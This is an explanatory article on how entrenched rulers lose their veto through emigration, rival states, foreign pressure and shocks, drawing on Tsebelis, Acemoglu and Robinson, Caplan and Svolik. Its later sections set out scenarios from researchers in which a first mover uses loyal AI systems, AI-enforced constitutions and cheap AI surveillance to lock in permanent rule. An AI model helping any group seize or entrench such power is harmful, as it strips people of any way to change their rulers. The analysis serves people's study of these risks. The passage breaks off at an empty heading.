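# Exit, external rivals and outside shocks as ways of dislodging an entrenched veto holder

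## Veto holders, entrenchment and the outside routes to change

A veto holder is a person, group or institution whose agreement is necessary before the rules of a society can change, such as a monarch, a ruling party, an upper chamber or an army command. It is entrenched when it can keep its veto against the wishes of the people who live under the rules, as South Africa's white-minority government did for more than four decades of apartheid. Foreign states, investors abroad, emigrant communities and other actors outside the veto holder's rule have often helped end entrenched rule, though how much they contributed is disputed in most of the famous cases. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the question of outside influence, because some of them expect that a state or company with a big enough lead in AI would leave no outsider able to act.

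### How a veto works

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, based a theory of policy change on the "veto player", an individual or collective actor whose agreement a policy decision requires. The constitution names some of these players, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States. Others owe their position to party politics, like the members of a governing coalition in Western Europe. "Veto holder" is a slightly broader term because it also includes rulers whose veto rests on force. Most of the theory depends on the assumption, stated in *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002), that no rational player accepts an outcome it does not prefer to the status quo. The status quo therefore survives unless every veto player prefers the same alternative to it. Tsebelis calls the set of such alternatives the winset of the status quo, and he uses its size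 to gauge how easily policy can change.

Suppose that three players must all agree before a country can alter the share of adults who may vote, and that the law now gives the vote to 30 per cent. Player A likes that figure best. B would choose 70 per cent and C would choose 90, and each player prefers whatever lies closer to its own favourite. B and C would both welcome any increase at all. A would lose by every one of them, so the winset is empty and the electorate stays at 30 per cent, although two players out of three want it more than doubled. In symbols, if *s* is the status quo and *pᵢ* the favourite position of player *i*, the winset contains every point *x* for which

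|*x* − *pᵢ*| < |*s* − *pᵢ*| for all players *i*.

If A softens and comes to prefer 40 per cent, it will accept anything between 30 and 50, so reform can go no further than 50 even if B and C want more. If A hardens and comes to prefer 20 per cent, policy stays where it is, since B and C refuse any cut. But if A is replaced by a new player, D, who prefers 60 per cent, every figure between 30 and 90 becomes possible. Tsebelis draws the same contrast in two dimensions, with an example in which policy stays where it was when one player's preferences change but can move when that player is replaced.

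He also proves that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because whatever four players all prefer to the status quo, any three of them prefer too. Moving two players further apart along a line cannot enlarge it either. But he shows that when a group holds the veto and decides by majority, the region that may contain acceptable alternatives grows as its members' views diverge, so a divided junta is easier to shift than a united one with the same average opinion.

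A lone dictator is a slightly odd limiting case because policy need not be stable in Tsebelis's sense when there is a single veto player. It follows the ruler's wishes, then the successor's when a successor takes over. The ruler's control over decisions stays fixed even when policy changes. Tsebelis mostly takes the list of veto players as given and asks what they can agree on, whereas dislodging an entrenched veto holder changes the list. He is also neutral about whether a capacity for change is good. A veto may protect civil rights, or it may protect a small minority's control of the government, as in his examples of the French *ancien régime* and South Africa.

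### How the internal routes close

People who dislike the rules can try to change them from within by complaining, voting or protesting, which social scientists call voice. The alternative is exit, which means leaving the jurisdiction or organisation or moving one's capital out of it. Through voice, people can seek any of the three kinds of change that Tsebelis (2025) distinguishes in *Changing the Rules*: ordinary laws and court rulings, which stay within the constitution; amendments, which alter it by its own procedure; and replacement of the whole constitution by general agreement, revolution or coup. Each kind is harder to achieve than the one before, and people turn to it when the easier one has failed.

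An amendment procedure can create a veto holder without naming one. In the book's second chapter, *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis places seven legislators in order on a line and requires six votes for an amendment. Five of them then move sharply to the right, three to positions that nobody in the old legislature held. They still cannot amend the constitution, because legislators 1 and 2 have not moved and any amendment needs the consent of at least one of them. If five votes suffice, a small amendment becomes possible, as far as the new position of legislator 3. A ruling group that writes the amendment procedure can therefore set the threshold just high enough that its own members can always block amendments.

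Judges usually decide whether an amendment has followed the right procedure, so judges loyal to the veto holder can strike down one that it failed to stop in the legislature. Revolutions and coups depend on soldiers, and a ruler who keeps their loyalty has little to fear from either. Replacing a constitution by agreement is hard even without military opposition. Chile recently tried twice to replace the constitution of the dictator Augusto Pinochet, using conventions that the constitution did not provide for, and both attempts failed.

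Scholars disagree about how much the written amendment procedure matters. Tsebelis reports that Ginsburg and Melton (2015) analysed 790 past and present constitutions, found that their institutional variables never reached statistical significance, and looked instead to a country's "amendment culture". Tsebelis holds the older view that the rules matter, and argues that more rigid constitutions have fewer amendments. But his argument concerns democracies, where the rule of law prevails. Where a party controls the courts and the army, the text probably matters less than whether the people who carry out orders keep doing so.

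### What outsiders can do

When voice is blocked, change may still come from abroad. People and capital can leave, as East Germans did in large numbers in 1989. Jurisdictions can compete, with better rules drawing residents and investment away from places with worse ones. This idea goes back to a 1956 paper by the economist Charles Tiebout, which Tsebelis cites for the claim that competition among the units of a federation promotes growth. Foreign governments, banks and customers can apply diplomatic and economic pressure, from trade embargoes to the refusal of loans. States can also go to war, and an imposed regime change occurs when one state removes another's government by force or the threat of force. Pressure can also be unplanned. An outside shock is an event that the veto holder did not cause and cannot veto, such as a drought, a debt crisis or the loss of a foreign patron.

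These routes act on a veto holder in different ways. Some make the veto more expensive to keep, some remove the holder, and some change what the holder or its supporters believe. Sanctions belong mainly under cost, as do the loss of skilled workers and the slow disadvantage of a country that falls behind its neighbours. An inequality helps to keep the reasoning about cost straight. It is only an aid to exposition, and nobody has measured its terms. Let *V* be what the status quo is worth to the holder, *C* the cost of outside pressure for as long as the holder refuses to give way, and *K* what conceding is worth to it. The holder concedes when

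*V* − *C* < *K*.

This fits Tsebelis's account with one adjustment, which he makes himself. He notes that players compare a proposal with the default, or what follows if they fail to agree, which may be worse than the old status quo. Outside pressure worsens the default. In the voting example, suppose that sanctions hurt player A as much as a 25-percentage-point shift away from its favourite figure. A will then accept any electorate below 55 per cent if the sanctions end in return. To get the 70 per cent that B wants, outsiders must apply pressure that hurts A more than a 40-point shift would.

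Much of the argument about sanctions depends on *K*, which their advocates can easily overlook. The officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 ruled for seven years, after which the leaders of the coup went to prison for life. A ruler who expects that ending will endure very severe pressure before giving way, and an amnesty or a guaranteed share of power may do more to move such a ruler than another embargo. Hardship among the subjects adds to *C* only so far as it reaches the holder or the people whose support the holder needs. Finally, the pressure has to stop when the holder concedes, because sanctions that would continue regardless add equally to both sides of the inequality and cancel out.

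Natural shocks raise the same difficulty, since agreeing to hold elections does not end a drought. Such a shock has to change *V*, for instance by cutting the revenue a ruler uses to pay soldiers and supporters, so that ruling loses more of its value than retirement does. It may also leave the ruler too weak to resist people who were waiting for a chance.

Removing A and putting D in its place requires no concession from A. The weakness of this route is that outsiders do not always know what D will want. A foreign army may change the rules along with the ruler, as the Allied occupation did in Japan after 1945, or it may install a new ruler who governs much like the old one.

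Beliefs are harder to observe than costs or removals. A richer or freer society next door can persuade a regime's subjects, and sometimes its own officials, that they could live differently. An entry at Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian states competing with other kinds of state face a dilemma, because they can avoid falling dangerously behind only by exposing their potential leaders to outside influences that weaken their conviction. Other events also combine effects. A war raises costs long before it removes anybody, and an exodus deprives a ruler of workers while showing those who stay how many of their neighbours have given up.

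### When nobody is left outside

Nearly all of these routes require an outsider. Emigrants need somewhere to go, competition requires a second jurisdiction, and a foreign example requires another country. Someone beyond the ruler's reach must be willing to refuse the loan or send the army. Even among shocks, a debt crisis requires creditors, and the loss of a patron requires an outside patron to begin with. Droughts and earthquakes are exceptions because they would strike a world government too, but only its own subjects could take advantage of the opening.

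In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the case without outsiders a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and it could be good or bad. Bostrom observes that in a world of many states, a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, be invaded, lose people to emigration or adopt ideas from abroad. None of these safeguards would operate in a bad singleton. A Cato Institute essay against world government also raises these concerns. It considers the chief dangers of world government to be stifled competition, the end of emigration and global despotism, each graver but less likely than the one before.

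AI might allow a first mover, meaning the state, company or group that first obtains AI far more capable than anyone else's, to become an entrenched veto holder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, when states expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. The lead could be eroded, as many have been, by diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developer to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. But in an intelligence explosion, where AI does the research that improves AI and each advance speeds up the next, the leader might advance faster than diffusion allows others to catch up.

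In Bostrom's extreme case, a leader has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 study by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organisation RAND, defines a related idea. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead faster than a rival's feasible policies can close it. The definition applies "absent large exogenous shocks", so it allows for the kind of event that has unsettled rulers before. It also describes a capacity for dominance, which a leader may choose not to use.

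A lead over foreign rivals would not by itself silence people at home, because every ruler so far has needed human beings to carry out orders. Under AI-enforced rules, AI systems do this work in place of officials and soldiers. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of work at a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, describes how this might work. The founders of such a system write a constitution, train an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack destroys it. As working versions learn and change, the original checks that they still have the same goal. The summary compares this to a United States in which Madison and Hamilton could return as ghosts to settle each dispute over what the Constitution means.

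Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, and officials grow old and retire. An AI system that replaced them would do neither if it worked as its founders intended, but that is a big assumption. Control at home and an economic lead over rivals could also reinforce each other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) raises the possibility that a small group might stage a coup, use obedient AIs to run the government and the wider economy, and then block the trade that would otherwise help rivals catch up. If the group succeeded at both, that would be a clear case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

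Some writers hold that entrenched rule ends because of rivals, and that AI could remove every rival. Others think that insiders decide the outcome and that outside events only give them an opportunity. Still others expect that even a leader in AI would face rivals able to stop it. They disagree about whether emigration forces a ruler to change, whether sanctions and isolation ended apartheid, whether military force changes the rules or only the ruler, whether an early lead in AI would widen until no rival could contest it, and whether people could still leave a dominant order that AI systems enforce.

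## The view that rivals end entrenched rule and that AI could remove all rivals

A ruler who can block a change at home usually cannot block it in the country next door. Writers who credit rivals with ending entrenched rule start from this fact. They cite the long competition among European states and the short lives of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes. Several writers now worry that AI could leave one ruler or government without any rivals.

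### Rivalry between states

The economic historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that Europe grew rich partly because nobody ruled all of it. A king who persecuted a skilled minority or taxed merchants too heavily could lose them to a neighbour, and a project that one court turned down might get funding from another. In the 1480s Columbus failed to interest the king of Portugal in his voyage, and he eventually got his ships from Spain. In China a single court controlled the whole coast, so when it ended Admiral Zheng He's ocean expeditions in 1433, his captains had no other Chinese government to turn to.

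Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, extended the argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He estimates that the Roman Empire at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's population, and that no later state ruled much more than a fifth. He considers the rulers who might have rebuilt a European empire, including Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and concludes that none of them had much chance. Because they failed, each European ruler held a veto only within his own territory. In Scheidel's view their failure made later growth possible, because kings who had to outspend and outfight their neighbours needed the cooperation of merchants, towns and parliaments.

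The obvious weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a single case, Europe. India also had many competing states for long periods and did not industrialise first, so fragmentation cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison also does not explain why a ruler would block a useful change, or when a foreign threat would lead the ruler to allow it.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a model of this choice. In its background to the economics prize they shared with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) says a key implication of their work is that people in power sometimes choose institutions that are inefficient for society as a whole. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) trace this to fear of losing power. New technology would enrich everyone, including the ruler, who taxes a share of output, but it may also weaken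 the ruler's hold on office. They call this the political replacement effect.

In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by *α*, a number greater than 1. The citizens then keep the ruler or bring in a rival. The ruler's advantage as the incumbent is *μ* if the change goes ahead and *γμ* if it does not, so a *γ* above 1 means that change erodes the advantage. Refusing has a political cost too, because citizens can expect a newcomer to adopt the technology. After innovating, the ruler keeps power with probability ½ + *μ*. After refusing, the probability is ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1), and neither figure can go below 0 or above 1. The ruler innovates when

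*α*(½ + *μ*) ≥ ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1).

Suppose that the technology would raise output by a fifth (*α* = 1.2), that *μ* is 0.1 and that *γ* is 5. The ruler has a 60 per cent chance of staying in power after innovating and an 80 per cent chance after refusing. Since 1.2 × 0.6 is 0.72, which is less than 0.8, the ruler refuses. A ruler with no incumbency advantage innovates because the citizens would otherwise throw him out, and one whom nobody can replace innovates because he has nothing to fear. Rulers in between block the change because they are strong enough to stop it and could lose power by allowing it. Blocking is also more likely when rulers draw large rents from land or office, and when the workforce has little education.

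Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign country that may invade in the next period and end the ruler's career. Output helps to win wars, so the chance of escaping invasion is *α*/(*φδ*) for a ruler who has innovated and 1/(*φδ*) for one who has not, capped at 1 as before. *φ* is the severity of the threat and *δ* is how advanced the potential invader is. If *φδ* is 2, these chances are 60 and 50 per cent. Innovating is now worth 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.432, and refusing is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the same ruler now innovates. He is still slightly less likely to survive if he does (36 per cent against 40), but what he would keep is worth a fifth more.

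The pressure from a foreign threat has a limit, however. Once the threat is bad enough to endanger the ruler whatever he does, making it worse reduces his chances of survival under either choice in the same proportion, so it does not change which choice is better. If *γ* were 6 instead of 5, refusing would give the ruler a 90 per cent chance of holding off domestic challengers, and he would refuse however formidable the enemy. This limit follows from the simple way the model ties the risk of invasion to output, and a real army's chance of victory might drop much more abruptly as it fell behind. But in the model, a foreign threat changes the decisions only of rulers who are already fairly close to giving way.

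Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to Japan and to Russia, where elites became much more favourable to industry after defeat in the Crimean War. They call such readings "necessarily speculative". They also cite a similar change in Austria-Hungary, but that change followed the revolution of 1848 and so owed more to a threat at home.

Japan fits the model best. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who had governed in the emperor's name since 1603, cut off most of the country's contact with the outside world in the 1630s. They forbade their subjects to go abroad and confined European trade to a Dutch post at Nagasaki. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, delivered a letter asking for trade, and promised to return for an answer. The shogun's officials knew that Britain had defeated China a decade earlier and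 that they had nothing to match Perry's guns. Their chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, asked the regional lords for advice, an unusual step that showed the lords how weak the government was. The shogunate soon lifted its ban on building large ships, and in March 1854 it signed a treaty opening two ports.

The shogunate then behaved much like the threatened ruler in the model. It opened a naval school with Dutch instructors, sent students abroad and began a modern dockyard with French help. But its fear of change proved justified. In 1858 it agreed to trade treaties without the emperor's approval, which turned many samurai against it. Samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū at first wanted to drive the foreigners out. After Western warships bombarded both domains in 1863 and 1864, their leaders bought Western rifles and used them against the shogun instead. In January 1868 they seized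 the palace in Kyoto and proclaimed the emperor's return to power, known as the Meiji Restoration. Within a decade the new government, though led by samurai, had abolished the domains, introduced conscription and ended the samurai's stipends.

The rulers who had kept Japan nearly closed for two centuries thus lost power within fifteen years of Perry's arrival. Unlike in 1945, however, no foreign army occupied the country. Japanese opponents overthrew the rulers under a foreign threat, so people who think insiders decide such outcomes can also cite the Restoration as evidence.

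### Foreign armies and disillusioned heirs

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument about totalitarian regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines these as regimes that try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. He quotes a passage from Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can fall. Foreigners can conquer it, misgovernment can drive the masses to revolt, a strong and discontented middle group can form, or the rulers can lose confidence in themselves. In Caplan's account, conquest and lost confidence explain nearly all the falls of totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century.

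Conquest ended Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan infers that Hitler could have ruled for life if he had picked fewer fights. Stalin and Mao picked fewer fights and ruled until they died. Their successors dismantled much of what they had built. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised the party. Gorbachev began moderate reforms after 1985 but lost control of them, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved. In China, Deng Xiaoping effectively privatised farming and moved gradually towards a market economy.

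Misery does not explain these changes. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. His earlier article, *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2007), criticised the economist Ludwig von Mises for holding that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. Caplan argued that Mises seriously overestimated how much the danger of revolution constrains a dictator.

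On this account, the successors changed their minds mainly because they saw richer and happier countries. Party elites were the most likely to travel, so they became the most disillusioned. Soviet leaders had also invited comparison with other countries from the start. *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (Popov 2014) opens with Lenin's 1919 statement that the productivity of labour mattered most for the victory of the new social order. By that test, a Soviet official who had seen a West German factory had reason to doubt socialism.

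A regime that shuts its country off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, does not escape the dilemma between exposure and backwardness that Caplan had described at Econlib, because its neighbours may eventually be able to remove it at little risk to themselves. He thinks the only complete escape is for the free countries to disappear. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without losing ground to anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. A world of a few totalitarian states, as in *1984*, would be nearly as safe for its rulers, though each additional country would raise the chance that one of them liberalised and made the rest look bad.

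Caplan admits that the evidence is thin, since the regimes of the Soviet bloc fell together and effectively count as one observation. The timing is also a problem, because the Soviet Communist Party ruled for nearly four decades after Stalin died, though the West was already richer by then. Caplan thinks the collapse was avoidable if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the leadership in 1985, so on his account it depended heavily on chance. In China, the example of richer countries may have changed how the Communist Party governed, but the party kept its veto. Rivals can also help a regime, because, as Orwell suggested, an enemy abroad keeps up ideological fervour at home.

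The argument is also limited because, as Caplan notes, the dilemma hardly affects ordinary authoritarian regimes, which have lasted well. Many give their citizens a tolerable standard of living, so their officials can travel and trade without becoming demoralized. If an AI-enforced order were merely authoritarian, a free country on its border might do little to destabilize it.

He gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he thinks a single world state is at most 20 per cent likely, since a 25 per cent risk under any higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent. He treats the figures as disciplined guesses, and in a post at Econlib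 (2008) he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. His practical worry was that people would unite the world to deal with a lesser threat, such as climate change, and find that unification was worse.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the danger much lower than Caplan's 5 per cent, partly because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not last forever. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, since Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts a thousand years, which might still end eventually. The disagreement over policy is more substantial. 80,000 Hours thinks that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk because it would help with other catastrophes, though it is unsure how to weigh that benefit against the risk.

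### A ruler with no rivals left

Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might let the nation that discovered it subjugate the others. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that a first mover could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Whether an early lead would widen is a separate dispute. The writers who extend his argument to AI mostly ask what would follow if someone did become dominant.

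In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list foreign intervention first among the reasons why past governments proved unstable. Their examples include the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it, and Japan, which had almost completely given up guns during its isolation and took them up again after Perry arrived. They also cite Caplan on the Soviet elite. They argue that none of this could happen in a world under one government.

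The other sources of instability are the ageing and death of rulers, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. AGI might remove all of these too, since software does not age and a ruler with enough loyal AI systems has little to fear from a new invention that someone else controls. But the succession problem may matter less than Caplan believed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality alone would not extend their rule by much.

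Finnveden and his co-authors then imagine a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, any number of reliably loyal AI systems and a determination to survive. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competitor of similar strength or settling space beyond its reach. They argue that this would be cheap. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI system to watch each person at all times. In 2022, eight advanced Nvidia chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than the world's average income. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and even at the slower rate the annual cost per person would drop below $2,500 within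 twenty years.

They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do damage across a centralised world that it could not do across a divided one. The argument also depends on AI staying loyal, and they accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. They claim such an institution is feasible but leave open how likely anyone is to build one. It would not have to be a tyranny, since citizens might still be able to change the laws by voting even if nobody could overthrow the institution.

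William MacAskill, a philosopher, draws the same lesson about competition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A world government, or one truly hegemonic country, would lose "one historically important source of pressure to change". A world dictator could still choose to hand over power or reconsider his values, but he would never have to defend them against anyone. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

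A hegemon of this kind need not stagnate economically, although Caplan supposed that a world state would. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a perfectly secure ruler adopts every useful technology because it can only add to his revenue. The subjects of such a government might see rapid economic growth but have no way to replace their rulers.

MacAskill adds that rivals might stop mattering even if several survived. In a defence-dominant world, holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage for a time, until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defence still had the advantage once people had invented every major technology, attackers would never find a way to overcome it, and whoever held territory then could keep it indefinitely. He considers this especially plausible between star systems.

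In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, perfect defence reduces the foreign threat *φ* to zero, so a ruler can block change as if no foreign country existed. But rivals have mattered in ways other than conquest. Even if no army could cross the border, a badly governed state's citizens and its ruler's heirs could still see and envy conditions abroad. Perfect defence would prevent all change in a world of separate states only if rulers also cut off this contact, or if the AI systems enforcing their rule were unaffected by it.

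### Lock-in escape velocity

A new world government would probably lack most of these protections in its early years, but MacAskill argues that it would not need them all at once. Suppose its leaders can make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to become very likely to last another 20, and those 20 to secure a further 40. Temporary security would then become permanent. He calls this lock-in escape velocity.

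He gives no yearly risks, but simple arithmetic shows what the idea requires. If *pₙ* is the chance of overthrow in period *n*, a regime survives the first *n* periods with probability

(1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*).

If a regime faces a constant 1 per cent risk of overthrow each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 37 per cent (0.99^100), and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. At any constant risk, however small, overthrow eventually becomes practically certain.

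If the risk instead halves from each period to the next, with MacAskill's period lengths, overthrow has a 10 per cent chance in the first 10 years, 5 per cent in the following 20, 2.5 per cent in the 40 after that, and so on. The regime begins with about the same yearly risk as before, but the risks add up to only 20 per cent even if the series never ends. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives the regime about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years is almost exactly the same.

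To have any chance of lasting forever, a regime must reduce its risk of overthrow fast enough for the sum of the risks over time to stay finite. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the regime would certainly fall eventually. The risk must also be able to shrink towards zero, but no ruler may be able to remove some small risks, such as an undiscovered flaw common to all the AI systems. A fixed risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would again leave only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, although this would be little comfort to the people who lived under the regime before it fell.

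### Empires that fell without a peer

China offers several tests of the view that only rivals end entrenched rule, and some count against it because the empire fell from within after its main rivals were gone. The state of Qin conquered the last of its six rivals in 221 BC and ruled the whole Chinese world. Rebels destroyed it about fifteen years later, after a revolt that began among conscripts. The Tang dynasty lasted much longer, from 618 to 907. Its two most powerful neighbours, the Tibetan empire and the Uyghur khaganate, both broke up in the 840s. The rebel Huang Chao took the Tang capital some forty years later, and one of his former commanders eventually deposed the last emperor.

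The fall of the Ming in 1644 is harder to classify. Rebels under Li Zicheng captured Beijing before the Manchus did, but years of war against the Manchus had drained the treasury that paid the army. Even the Qin case is complicated, because nobles from the conquered states led much of the rebellion, and the memory of those former rivals evidently helped them find followers. Still, these empires show that a ruler can lose power to his own subjects when he has no equal abroad.

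The governments that followed the rebellions fit the theory better. The Han followed the Qin, and the Song followed the Tang after some decades of division, but each new dynasty again had an emperor at the head of an imperial bureaucracy. The rebellions had replaced the veto holder without abolishing the office. The monarchy survived until the revolution of 1911–12, by which time foreign powers had repeatedly defeated China and many educated Chinese had studied in Japan. Revolt without rivals may therefore replace rulers fairly often but seldom change the kind of rule, although a single country's history cannot establish this.

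Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that AI would also end revolts. They argue that replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would rule out coups and revolutions in which the regime's own supporters take part or stand aside, and that a large enough advantage in force would rule out those that could succeed against a loyal army. The Tang emperors, by contrast, depended on military governors who could keep the taxes they collected and choose their own side, and conscripts whom the Qin had called up for garrison duty began the revolt against it. MacAskill goes further and suggests that a future dictator might not even need surveillance, because most of his subjects could be AI systems designed to prefer his rule.

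This answers the Chinese examples only by adding a second condition to the original argument. Having no rivals did not protect past rulers from their own followers, so the case for permanent rule also depends on AI replacing those followers and staying loyal. A first mover would have to replace them while still relying on human engineers, officers and technicians, any of whom might refuse to help. Those years matter most in the escape velocity calculation, because more than half of the regime's total risk of overthrow falls in the first decade.

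## The view that insiders decide and outside events only give them an opening

Officers and officials have removed far more dictators than foreign armies have. Writers who stress this record think a ruler falls when the people whose help he needs stop helping him. In their view, a lost war, an embargo or a drought matters only if it leads those people, or the ruler's subjects, to act against him.

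### How dictators lose office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He left out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, since a leader may have accepted those. He could establish how 303 of the leaders fell.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
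|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He therefore counts both Khrushchev's removal in 1964 by colleagues, who replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev, and Kwame Nkrumah's overthrow by officers in Ghana in 1966. Coups still far outnumber the other causes of removal if one ignores leaders who lasted less than a year.

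Insiders also decided the outcome of some uprisings. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. As the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

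Svolik's figures count leaders, and a regime can outlast its leader, as the Soviet Communist Party outlasted Khrushchev by 27 years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) therefore built a separate data set that records when and how each autocratic regime broke down between 1946 and 2010, and whether a democracy or another autocracy followed. Svolik's shares also do not show how often each method succeeds when tried. Foreign states seldom invade to remove a ruler, so interventions could account for 5 per cent of the falls and still succeed quite often.

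Svolik himself adds a qualification that matters more here because it concerns the most entrenched rulers. A dictator's allies can usually check him only by threatening to replace him. They can never be sure that a coup would succeed, so they may let him take a little more power than they agreed to. If he gets away with this several times, he may become too strong for them to threaten. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and he finds that when they lose power, their inner circle is seldom responsible. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising helped by NATO's air forces brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. For rulers like these, the 5 per cent figure probably understates how much foreign force matters.

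### Why rulers rarely trade power for relief

Outside pressure can work well when the demand is small. In *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions* (2000), the economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg describe a trade dispute in which American officials wanted France to stop restricting American access to European markets. The officials reportedly proposed import measures against wines that came only from the home districts of the French politicians responsible. Those politicians could give way and keep their seats. Each side could also have punished the other for breaking the bargain. For example, if the United States had kept its measures in place, France could have gone back to restricting American goods.

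A ruler who resigns gives up those means. Svolik argues that dictatorships lack any independent authority that can enforce agreements among the powerful, and that violence can always ultimately settle their disputes. He mainly discusses bargains between a ruler and his allies, but no independent authority can enforce a bargain over retirement either. Even if the opposition sincerely offers an amnesty, a later government can cancel it once the former ruler has no troops.

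The inequality for concessions given earlier, *V* − *C* < *K*, can include this danger. Let *S* be what a safe retirement is worth to the ruler, *P* what prison is worth, and *q* the chance that his successors break their promise. The value of conceding is then

*K* = (1 − *q*)*S* + *qP*.

Suppose that office is worth 100 to the ruler, sanctions reduce that by 50, a safe retirement is worth 60 and prison is worth nothing. If he fully trusts a promise of safe retirement, he leaves, because 60 is more than the 50 he would get by staying. If he sees a one-in-four chance of being betrayed and imprisoned, retirement is worth only 45 and he stays. To get him to leave, outsiders must either reduce the value of office by more than 55 in total or find him a better guarantee.

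Foreign guarantees have failed too. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in August 2003 and accepted asylum in Nigeria. In 2006 Nigeria agreed to hand him over at the request of Liberia's new president, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Augusto Pinochet had stronger protection than a promise, because he kept command of Chile's army for eight years after he left the presidency. British police arrested him in London within months of his giving up that command. Idi Amin of Uganda, however, lived in Saudi Arabia for more than twenty years, until his death. A ruler considering exile cannot know which of these outcomes to expect.

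Policy concessions can carry a milder form of the same risk if they make the ruler easier to attack later. Qaddafi gave up his programmes for weapons of mass destruction in 2003 and stayed in office, so the deal looked like a success for outside pressure. After rebels with NATO support overthrew him in 2011, North Korean officials cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

The distinction helps to explain why authoritarian governments can comply with some sanctions without liberalising. In *The Politics of Sanctions Compliance*, Corda (2022) explains compliance in Eritrea, Iran and Sudan by the position of domestic veto players, although most scholars expect authoritarian governments to defy sanctions. On her account, people inside the country determined the response to foreign governments' demands.

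### Sanctions and the groups that gain or lose

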